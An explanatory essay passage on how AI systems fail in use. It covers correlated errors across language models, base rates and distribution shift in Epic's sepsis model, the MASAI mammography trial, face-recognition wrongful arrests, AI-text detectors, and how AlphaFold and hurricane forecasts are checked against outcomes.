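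Dreyfuss and Raux also showed parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some were odder than others. For example, answering a question about car seats with advice about baby food would be an odder mistake than answering it with advice about where to fit the seat. Of the parents who saw the odder mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over one to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable mistakes. A person who made such an odd mistake would probably be confused about much else, but it was a poor guide to this chatbot's other answers, a large majority of which parents rated as highly useful.

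Biswas and colleagues measured the carryover directly. Each of their 240 participants worked with one simulated assistant on three tasks. A script fixed its accuracy at 30% for checking grammar, 60% for planning trips and 90% for answering questions about pictures. After each answer, participants estimated the chance that the next one would be right. Participants whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with estimates 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, participants moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required.

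Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict. The participants did not know about the script, and one system's skills may well have common causes. In the formula above, someone who set s at 0.3 would show a carryover of 3 points in 10. The slow updating within tasks is better evidence of poor reasoning, because there the participants were watching what they had to estimate.

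### Causes that different systems share

AI products with different labels may still share many causes of failure. A small number of general-purpose models now underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one of these models can spread to every application that depends on it. Two products built on the same model may therefore share nearly all the causes of some kinds of error.

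Task-specific systems can also fail for the same reason. Two tumour detectors from rival companies may both do badly on a group of women missing from the archive on which both were trained. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* describes how research led by Rishi Bommasani on deployed vision, speech and language systems found people whom every available system failed. Testing a single model cannot reveal this pattern.

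Other causes affect the whole industry. If vendors profit from releasing products early and buyers can't check their claims, weak testing may let through bad systems that share no data or code. The worked example left this out by assuming that exactly one system in five is bad. Suppose instead that the proportion is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. A's failure makes the higher figure more likely, and B's expected failure rate rises from 14% to just over 15%, even with no direct link between them. One failure is therefore weak evidence about the industry. A long run of failures from unrelated vendors would be stronger evidence, and in this example would push B's expected rate towards 18.5%.

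### Whether different language models make the same mistakes

Since 2025, researchers have tested how often language models from different companies fail on the same cases. This overlap is separate from how often each model fails, because even two good models can share most of their few errors.

A common measure of how much two models' errors overlap is the number of cases both got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. *FinGREAT* (2026) reports it for 44 models that classified 483 financial passages. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were each wrong on 35 passages. They were both wrong on 27 of the 43 passages that at least one got wrong, an overlap of 0.63. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared only two or three. When one model was wrong, the other was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with 7% across all passages. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and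 Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found an average overlap of 0.52 on one document-labelling task in political science, where unrelated errors would have given about 0.13.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models choose the same wrong answer. In a test of 71 models on one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies, which suggests that shared errors may become more common as models improve.

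In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Part of this gap is harmless, because some applicants suit the job badly and any sensible ranking would leave them out.

Language models seem to agree even more closely when they forecast events, but the measure exaggerates their agreement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about world events. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any particular mistake about the world. Spiro suggests that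 the models might fail alike because they learn from much the same public text, go through similar training on human feedback, and have similar architectures.

Another possibility is that the fault lies in the questions. In *LR-Robot* (2026), five language models sorted 417 research papers by topic and method, and their errors fell on the same papers, often ones that fitted several categories. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make this a general reply to Kim and colleagues, with whom they have an author in common. They use a model from educational testing:

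Probability of a right answer = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is a model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates able models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. When Jo and colleagues let d vary between questions, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

That result doesn't rule out blind spots shared by all the language models, as Jo and colleagues explain. They had to estimate how easy each question was from the models' own answers, so questions that all the models got wrong because of a shared blind spot would look hard. They demonstrated the problem with 40 random forests, classifiers that each combine many decision trees. The forests' errors seemed unrelated when the researchers analysed the forests alone, but shared errors became visible once they added other kinds of classifier that got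 some of the same cases right.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. They found that models agreed on wrong answers more often than chance, even after allowing for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. This agreement was about half as strong among pairs of models whose ordinary writing shared the fewest patterns as among pairs that shared the most. But their baseline does not allow for some questions being harder than others, so Jo and colleagues' objection still applies to part of the result.

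The overlap also varies greatly by task, and models from the same developer don't always fail on the same questions. *Feedback Friction* (2025) compared three Llama models, all from Meta. On AIME, a mathematics competition, all three failed on 5 of the 14 questions that at least one of them got wrong. On five-digit multiplication, all three failed on only 0.7% of the questions that at least one got wrong, perhaps because a long calculation can go wrong at any step.

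A second model that fails on the same questions as the first is a poor check on it, whether the cause lies in the models or in the questions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Knight and Leveson had earlier found the same weakness in human programmers, whose separately written programs for one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance.

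When models make the same error, the cause matters for choosing a better check. If the models share a blind spot, a person or another kind of system may catch the error, but if the question is ambiguous, a person may get it wrong too.

### Whether language models and classifiers fail together

Fewer studies compare the errors of language models with those of classifiers. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) compared three language models with mDeBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, at judging whether product reviews were positive or negative. The classifier's errors overlapped with each language model's by only about 24%, which, according to the paper, suggests that the two kinds of system fail on different reviews.

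The other figures make the difference look smaller. The best single model was wrong on 3.2% to 3.8% of reviews, and all the models were wrong on the same 2%. So more than half of the best model's mistakes were on reviews that all the others also got wrong. The overlap was low partly because the classifier made many errors of its own.

The contrast is clearer in detecting money laundering. In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a conventional machine-learning model missed 43% of the illicit transactions, but about 85% of those it flagged were illicit. Most of the language models caught far more of the illicit transactions, but they flagged nearly three times as many transactions as were actually illicit. In a selected set of test cases, the conventional model was right and the language model GPT-OSS-120B wrong on 2,123 transactions, almost all of them innocent. The reverse was true of 433 transactions,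 almost all of them illicit. A bank that used one model's record to judge the other would expect the wrong kind of error. Combining the two would be hard, because the bank would need a way to tell which one to believe in each case.

### Which inferences are sound

A fault in a base model is good evidence that other products built on it have the same fault, at least for similar tasks. If an assistant built on Qwen3 misreads drug doses at one hospital, other hospitals with assistants built on the same model should check for that error straight away. Their vendors' additions may prevent it, but the hospitals have no reason to assume so.

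When one language model gets a question wrong, others are more likely to get it wrong too, even if they come from different companies. Agreement between two chatbots therefore deserves much less weight than agreement between two independent witnesses. To check whether a chatbot's summary has left out an allergy, a hospital should compare the summary with the allergy list in the patient's record rather than ask a second chatbot.

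Inferring a model's reliability on one task from its performance on another is riskier. Some carryover is reasonable to expect, but how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how much, so a model that succeeds on a hard task still needs to be tested on an easy one.

A particular error by a chatbot is very little evidence about a sepsis score, and the same is true in reverse. A doctor who catches a chatbot inventing a reference has learned something about the chatbot but has no reason yet to ignore sepsis alerts. A hospital board has even less reason to approve a chatbot because its mammogram software works, since one system's success is weak evidence even about a closely linked system.

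The doctor would have more reason to question the sepsis score after learning that the hospital had introduced the chatbot without testing it on any local records. The same managers may have bought the score, and they could have been just as careless with it. It would then make sense to ask whether anyone had tested the score on the hospital's own patients, and to use the results to decide how much to rely on its alerts.

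## How classifiers and detectors fail in use

A hospital can decide how far to rely on a sepsis alert more easily than on a chatbot's summaries, because it can count the alert's errors before anyone depends on it. A classifier's test cases come with accepted answers, so the developer can count every result as a true alarm, a false alarm, a missed case or a correct non-alarm.

But the totals depend on the cases, threshold and labels used to calculate them. If a hospital's patients, threshold or definition of sepsis differ from the developer's, its error rates will usually differ too, even though the software runs the same way.

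### Thresholds and base rates

Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false alarms but increases misses. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes a test of the second version of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in and around Boston. The software scored patients on 198,494 hospital visits in 2024 without showing staff the scores. At a threshold of 9 out of 100, it flagged 82% of the visits with sepsis and gave false alarms on 19% of those without.

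Some owners of face-recognition systems set the threshold to meet a security goal, while others set it to limit how many candidates reach human reviewers, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide to the institute's face-recognition tests. The error rate on a vendor's fact sheet may therefore have been measured at a threshold that the buyer will never use.

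Flagging 82% of sepsis and 19% of everything else may sound tolerable, but only 11% of the flagged visits in Boston involved sepsis. The reason is the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the cases the system receives. Here it was 2.9%, so the small share of healthy patients who set off an alarm still greatly outnumbered the patients with sepsis. If b is the base rate:

Share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

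Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% examines 10,000 cases in each of two places.

| | 0.5% of cases are positive | 20% of cases are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 50 | 2,000 |
| True alarms | 45 | 1,800 |
| Negative cases | 9,950 | 8,000 |
| False alarms | about 498 | 400 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 8% | 82% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. Developers often test on collections with many positive cases, because rare cases are slow to gather, so a buyer who sees the 82% may be surprised by a much lower figure in use. Better sensitivity would hardly help in the first column, since even if the classifier caught all 50 positive cases, only 9% of its alarms would be true. Raising its specificity to 99.5% instead would bring the figure to 47%.

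The same effect appears in the four health systems where Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second version. The model was better at distinguishing septic from non-septic patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland (AUROC 0.92) than at Oregon Health & Science University (0.85). But when the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each, 20% of flagged patients in Cleveland had sepsis and 26% in Oregon. Sepsis was more common among the Oregon patients (6.4% against 1.8%). If it had been as common in Cleveland as in Oregon, about half of Cleveland's alerts would have been correct.

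How often an alarm is right also depends on what counts as an alarm. At the University of Michigan, 13% of the patients whose score ever crossed the threshold went on to develop sepsis. But nurses respond to individual alerts, and only about 2% of the scores above the threshold came within four hours of the onset of sepsis.

### Distribution shift in Epic's sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 researchers at Michigan Medicine published a test on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations, excluding scores that came after a clinician had intervened. They found an AUROC of 0.63, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later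 pooled three studies with 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results differed widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites a range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Part of the explanation is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. A plausible reason is that someone on chemotherapy, for example, may have abnormal blood counts and a fast pulse without having sepsis.

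For the second version, Epic changed the type of model and let each hospital retrain it on its own records. This raised the AUROC from 0.65–0.84 to 0.82–0.92 on the same patients in Wong and colleagues' four health systems, and roughly doubled the share of flagged patients who had sepsis. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reported that an Epic spokesperson pointed to these results when the meta-analysis came out, and noted that most of the pooled studies had tested first-generation models. That is a fair reply, although more than 100 organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025.

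The newer figures come from four health systems that had all retrained the model, so they don't measure how it performs without retraining. Wong and colleagues also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total.

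A hospital's mix of patients can also inflate a model's score. In the Boston test, the overall AUROC was 0.89, but it was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. They are easy to tell apart from very ill patients, which raises the overall AUROC. A doctor on a ward has the harder job of identifying sepsis among patients who are all ill enough to be admitted.

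Classifiers don't always fail on data that differs from their training data. In *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026) tested a BERT classifier, trained on fiction by people, on stories by language models. It labels each sentence by how it presents physical space, for instance as somewhere to move through or as a source of mood. Two people labelled 600 sentences from the stories by hand, and the classifier was right on 78.0% of them. The two people had agreed on only 79.2%, so there was little room to do better. The classifier's performance was less consistent on stories by one of the four models, which nobody could have known without labelling some of them.

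### Shortcuts and faulty labels

A classifier can also do well on a test for the wrong reason. Training rewards the use of any cue that correlates with the right label, even one unrelated to the condition. Researchers call reliance on such unrelated cues shortcut learning.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on X-rays from two hospitals. About 34% of the images from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. A network could tell which hospital an X-ray came from almost every time, and ranking the images by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.86. The pneumonia model scored 0.93 on new images from the same two hospitals but 0.82 on images from a third. A held-out test set from the original hospitals could not have exposed the problem,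 because the shortcut of identifying the hospital worked there too.

The first Epic model had a less obvious shortcut. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. A score that rises after the order can look accurate in an evaluation without giving the doctor any new information. Wong and colleagues checked the second version for this problem by counting only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. Its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so most of its accuracy does not depend on clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

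Errors in the labels are harder to spot, because everyone checks the model against them. For the first version of its model, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes. One of the Michigan researchers said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone gave an imprecise definition that mattered little to patients or hospitals. So the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's reflects different definitions of sepsis as well as different patients.

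The Boston test shows how much the definition can matter. The researchers compared one set of scores with three standard definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |

A vendor could quote 0.94 and a critic 0.85 for the same model in the same hospitals, and both would be telling the truth.

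### Mammography software in a randomised trial

The best way to address these problems is to test the system on the people it is meant for, then wait to find out what it missed. The MASAI trial in Sweden did this for breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

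MASAI's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. The German study described earlier counted a woman as healthy if everyone had missed her tumour. MASAI found many such tumours during follow-up and counted them as misses.

| | With software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
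| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Its headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", overstates the trial's result. The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers had set out to show that the software made interval cancers at most 20% more common, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that standard.

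The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with the software and 262 without, a difference of 76, while interval cancers differed by only 11. Most of the gain therefore comes from finding extra cancers. Some of these would have been found at the next screening round, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have caused harm, but two years of follow-up can't distinguish between the two groups.

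Even so, this is strong evidence, much better than that for most medical software. It shows how radiologists perform with the software in Swedish screening, which is what a similar programme needs to know, but not how the software would perform alone. The high specificity matters most for the women screened, because fewer than 1% of them had cancer. By the same arithmetic, about 30% of the women called back in the software group had cancer, compared with 25% in the control group.

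### Face searches and forced answers

A classifier has to pick from its fixed set of labels whatever the input is. If someone gives a pneumonia detector a photograph of a dog, it will return a probability of pneumonia. Developers can add a check that rejects strange inputs, but the check is another classifier with errors of its own.

This problem is acute in police face searches. The software turns a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the list for each photograph in a database, and gives each photograph a similarity score. For automatic decisions, such as whether to let someone board a plane, the system reports a match only above a high threshold. For investigations, police commonly set the threshold to zero and review the top few candidates, so the search returns somebody even when the person in the picture isn't in the database. NIST warns that the scores are not probabilities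 of a match.

Searching a larger database produces more false matches. One false match in a million comparisons is a good rate for unlocking a phone, but at the same threshold, searching 12 million photographs of other people would produce about twelve false matches on average.

The best algorithms can now handle searches on this scale. In *Face Recognition*, slides from a talk, NIST specialist Grother (2026) describes a search for his own 2004 portrait among 12 million other people. Algorithms ranked him first, with a high score, even from a full-profile photograph taken ten years later, though they failed on a few poor pictures. One man's photographs don't give an error rate, but NIST's larger tests also show steady progress. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor that came first in most of the latest search tests, reports over 40% fewer errors than with its 2025 entry on a test with visa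 and border photographs.

According to Grother, a search succeeds every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is good enough. Police looking for a stranger often can't tell whether that person is in the database. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) had already cautioned that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots, which, unlike frames from a bank's security camera, are taken with the subject's cooperation and an attendant present. Very poor images can produce false matches as well as misses. Grother shows pictures of two different people that get a high similarity score, and one picture is only 32 by 24 pixels.

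Error rates also vary between groups of people. For one algorithm in NIST's guide, false alarms were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which gave more chances for a false match but explains only a small part of the gap. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so police who buy a system need to know how much its error rates vary between groups.

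### When a candidate becomes a verdict

In July 2025 US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, a city she says she has never visited. She spent more than five months in custody. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), police in neighbouring West Fargo had run a face search on photographs from fake identity cards that suspects in a bank fraud had used, and the search pointed to Lipps. Detectives in Fargo wrongly assumed that West Fargo police had also run the search on the bank's surveillance images. The Fargo police chief said that the person who carries a fake card may not be the person in its photograph.

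So the software may not have made an error. If the face on the card was Lipps's, the software found the right woman and the detectives drew the wrong conclusion. West Fargo's police had the same result and decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anybody. Lipps sued Fargo and a detective in September 2026 (Ratanpal, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026), and the city has since asked the court to dismiss the case (Electric 94.9, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*, 2026).

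Other police forces have made the same mistake of treating a possible match as proof of identity. ACLU's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists the known American cases. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes one of them, in which police in Florida used a match to discount a man's statement that he had been more than 300 miles away. The list can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody has published how many searches police ran or how many wrongful arrests went unnoticed. The cases do show that human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewer has no other evidence or ignores it.

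In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a lawsuit proceed against a detective accused of arresting Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud on a face match alone. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). According to the complaint, the department's own policy treated matches only as leads.

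Osorio could at least show that he hadn't been at the bank. A student whose essay a detector labels as AI-written usually has no such decisive evidence, which makes false alarms from these detectors especially harmful. The detectors vary greatly. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on human and AI text of many kinds and lengths. The commercial detectors did better, and one of them, Pangram, had error rates close to zero, even on short passages and on text that other software had reworded to avoid detection. Only Pangram could keep false alarms to 0.5% of human-written texts without losing accuracy.

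That is far better than the reputation of such tools suggests, but the share of flags that are correct still depends on the base rate. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. If one essay in ten is AI-written, 95% of its flags are correct. If one in a hundred is, only 66% are, and a university that checks 10,000 essays would wrongly accuse about 50 students.

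A much less accurate detector can still be very useful if people treat its output as a list of places to look. The Nazca desert in Peru contains figures, or geoglyphs, that people made about two thousand years ago by moving stones, and many are small and faint. *AI-accelerated Nazca survey nearly doubles the number of known figurative geoglyphs* (Sakai, Sakurai and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers trained a model on known examples and ran it on aerial photographs of the whole region. Archaeologists reviewed its suggestions and rejected about 35 for each one that seemed promising, which left 1,309 candidates. They visited some of these on foot and confirmed 303 new figures in six months of fieldwork. Researchers had found 430 over nearly a century before that.

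By the standard of the sepsis alerts, a detector whose suggestions are wrong 97% of the time is terrible. But a false alarm here cost a glance at a photograph, and nobody announced a discovery until an archaeologist had stood in front of it. If p is the chance that an alarm is true, acting on it is worthwhile when:

p × (benefit of acting on a true alarm) > (1 − p) × (cost of acting on a false one)

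If one glance in 36 leads to a find, the find has to be worth more than the 35 wasted glances, which it obviously is. A 90% probability of being right isn't nearly enough to justify jailing someone for months. The police could reduce the harm from a false match by responding to matches with a check of the suspect's whereabouts, and then even a weak candidate might be worth having.

Misses are harder to assess because they go unnoticed unless someone looks independently. The archaeologists found 59 of the 303 figures during fieldwork without any suggestion from the model, so its list was clearly incomplete. A missed geoglyph can still be found later, but a missed case of sepsis may be fatal, which is why hospitals tolerate so many false alarms.

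### Predicting people's futures

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the worst uses of AI are those that forecast how individual lives will go. Each of these tools has a single, narrow task, but they say those that assess defendants are only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

Their main explanation is that the data don't contain the information needed. They imagine three defendants who get the same risk score because they have the same age, criminal record and family background. One is deeply remorseful, one is innocent and the third is eager to finish the crime. People also change their behavior in response to being scored. One proposal would have given donated kidneys first to the patients predicted to live longest after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have moved up the queue, which would have given people with kidney disease a reason to take less care of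 themselves. The planners noticed this and dropped the proposal.

Good experimental evidence supports the claim that lives are hard to predict. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams detailed data on thousands of American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and eviction. Even for the most predictable outcomes, the best entries explained only about a fifth of the variation and did little better than a simple formula with four inputs.

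Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise how organisations use the forecasts. An algorithm estimated that an 85-year-old woman would be ready to leave care after 17 days. Her insurer stopped paying on schedule, though she was still in severe pain and couldn't push a walker without help. Such tools are appealing because they save people the work of deciding, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this also removes accountability.

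The best reply is that someone has to make many of these decisions anyway, so the predictions should be compared with those of the judge or manager who would otherwise make them. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) made that comparison for bail in New York City. In their simulation, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first, would have cut missed court appearances by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 42% without more missed appearances. The gains in practice could be much smaller, because the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and real judges might overrule the scores.

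The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a score can predict poorly for any one defendant and still do better than a judge over thousands of cases. That supports using a tested score to inform bail decisions, where a hearing takes place anyway. It does not support the insurer, which used an algorithm instead of looking at the patient, or companies that claim to judge a job applicant's character from a 30-second video but have published no verifiable evidence that they can.

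It is less certain that predicting people's futures is the least reliable use of AI. Epic's first sepsis model forecast a medical event only hours ahead, and it also performed poorly, with a pooled AUROC of 0.65. But the model got much better with a new design and local data, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect many of the flaws in social prediction to remain. The result from the 160 teams suggests they are right, at least for forecasts years ahead.

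These systems all have narrow tasks, from reading mammograms to assessing defendants, but their accuracy ranges from excellent to barely better than chance. Although a narrow task doesn't make errors rare, it lets a hospital, court or university measure how often a system is wrong among the people it will be used on, and they have little excuse for not doing so.

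## How specialist models in science are checked against the world

Some specialist models in science have earned trust quickly because their predictions can be checked against natural outcomes that the developer can't influence. A hurricane forecast, for example, can be compared within days with where the storm came ashore. This takes much less interpretation than scoring a hospital's sepsis alert, which requires someone to decide first what counts as sepsis. But fields differ in how soon outcomes are known and for which cases, so a good record is stronger evidence of reliability in some fields than in others.

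### Blind tests of protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape on which much of its function depends. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994 researchers have held a contest every two years, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), to test how well computers can predict protein shapes. The organisers collect the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes a laboratory has measured but not published, or is about to measure. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements. Because the measurements are unpublished when teams make their predictions, teams can't tune their models to them, and the training data can't already contain them.

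For the main score, the assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and calculate:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of residues that lie within 1 ångström of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, slightly less than the width of a carbon atom. If the four percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is about 84. In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4, and researchers treat scores above about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone as 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

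*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (2025) reports that the teams in the 2024 contest found the right overall fold for every domain, a part of a protein that folds as a unit. Complexes of several proteins were much harder. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (2025), more than 30% of the complexes were very difficult, and each team got only about a quarter of those right. Many of the difficult complexes were antibodies attached to the proteins they recognize. AlphaFold relies partly on comparing related sequences from many species, since positions that change together over evolution probably touch. An antibody and the protein it recognizes have no such shared history. However, one team that didn't use AlphaFold as its main tool succeeded on over 60% of the antibody complexes, so the difficulty may lie partly in the method.

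### AlphaFold's confidence scores

People mostly use AlphaFold on proteins whose structures nobody has measured, so they have to rely on its confidence scores. Each residue gets a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the predicted distances between that residue and its neighbours match the true distances. AlphaFold learned to estimate this during training by predicting how its own output would score against known structures.

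Jumper and colleagues checked the estimate on 10,795 protein chains from recently published structures. The best-fitting line was:

true score = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

Chains with an average pLDDT of 90 had a true score of about 89 on average, but the match was much looser for individual chains (the correlation was 0.76).

A second score, the predicted aligned error, covers relative positions. For each pair of residues i and j, it estimates how many ångströms out of place j would be if the predicted and true structures were lined up at i. Suppose a protein has two rigid domains, each with a pLDDT of 92, joined by a floppy link, and the predicted aligned error between them is 25 ångströms. Each domain is probably right, but the predicted angle between them means almost nothing. A biologist who looked only at pLDDT could base a theory about how the domains touch on an arrangement that AlphaFold's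 output marks as unreliable.

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024) compared predictions directly with X-ray data. Even where AlphaFold's confidence scores were highest, typical errors were about twice those of good laboratory structures, and around a tenth of the predictions had errors big enough to undermine detailed work such as drug design.

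Some of the failures are easier to anticipate. Many proteins have disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. AlphaFold still draws a shape for these regions but usually gives it a pLDDT below 50, so a low score is a useful sign of disorder. The exceptions are regions that fold only when they attach to a partner. Alderson, Pritišanac and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic identification of conditionally folded intrinsically disordered regions by AlphaFold2*, found that AlphaFold often gives such a region its folded shape with high confidence, even though the protein may not have that shape most of the time.

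When a mutation swaps one residue, AlphaFold tends to return nearly the same structure even if the real protein would unfold, because the swap hardly changes the set of related sequences it uses. Buel and Walters (2022) showed this for mutations known to disrupt folding, in *Can AlphaFold2 predict the impact of missense mutations on structure?* Others have since found that small shifts in the predicted structure do carry some information about a mutation's effects. But an unchanged predicted structure and confidence score are not evidence that a patient's mutation is harmless.

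AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how small molecules attach to proteins, can fail in much the same way. In *Investigating whether deep-learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) took a protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP and replaced the residues that hold ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still placed ATP in the same pocket. They seem to have learned where ATP usually goes in proteins of this family rather than what keeps it there. This is a serious weakness for drug designers, because their candidate molecules are new.

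### How forecasters score a hurricane model

Weather models get their answers much sooner. Services compare each day's forecasts with what instruments then record, and the US National Hurricane Center makes a new forecast for each storm every six hours. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain how the center scores them. For track, the error is the distance between the forecast position of the storm's centre and its actual position. For intensity, it is the difference in maximum wind speed. Some storms are easier to forecast than others, so the center also calculates skill:

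Skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The track baseline is a simple statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, official 48-hour forecasts were off by an average of 53 nautical miles and had a skill of 72%, which implies a baseline error of about 190 nautical miles.

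Even for storm forecasts, people construct the ground truth. Analysts review each storm afterward and draw a smoothed "best track", which can differ by 5 or 10 miles from where a well-observed storm was at a given moment. That difference is large compared with the error of 12-hour forecasts, which averaged 20 nautical miles, but hardly matters for five-day forecasts, whose error averaged 162 nautical miles.

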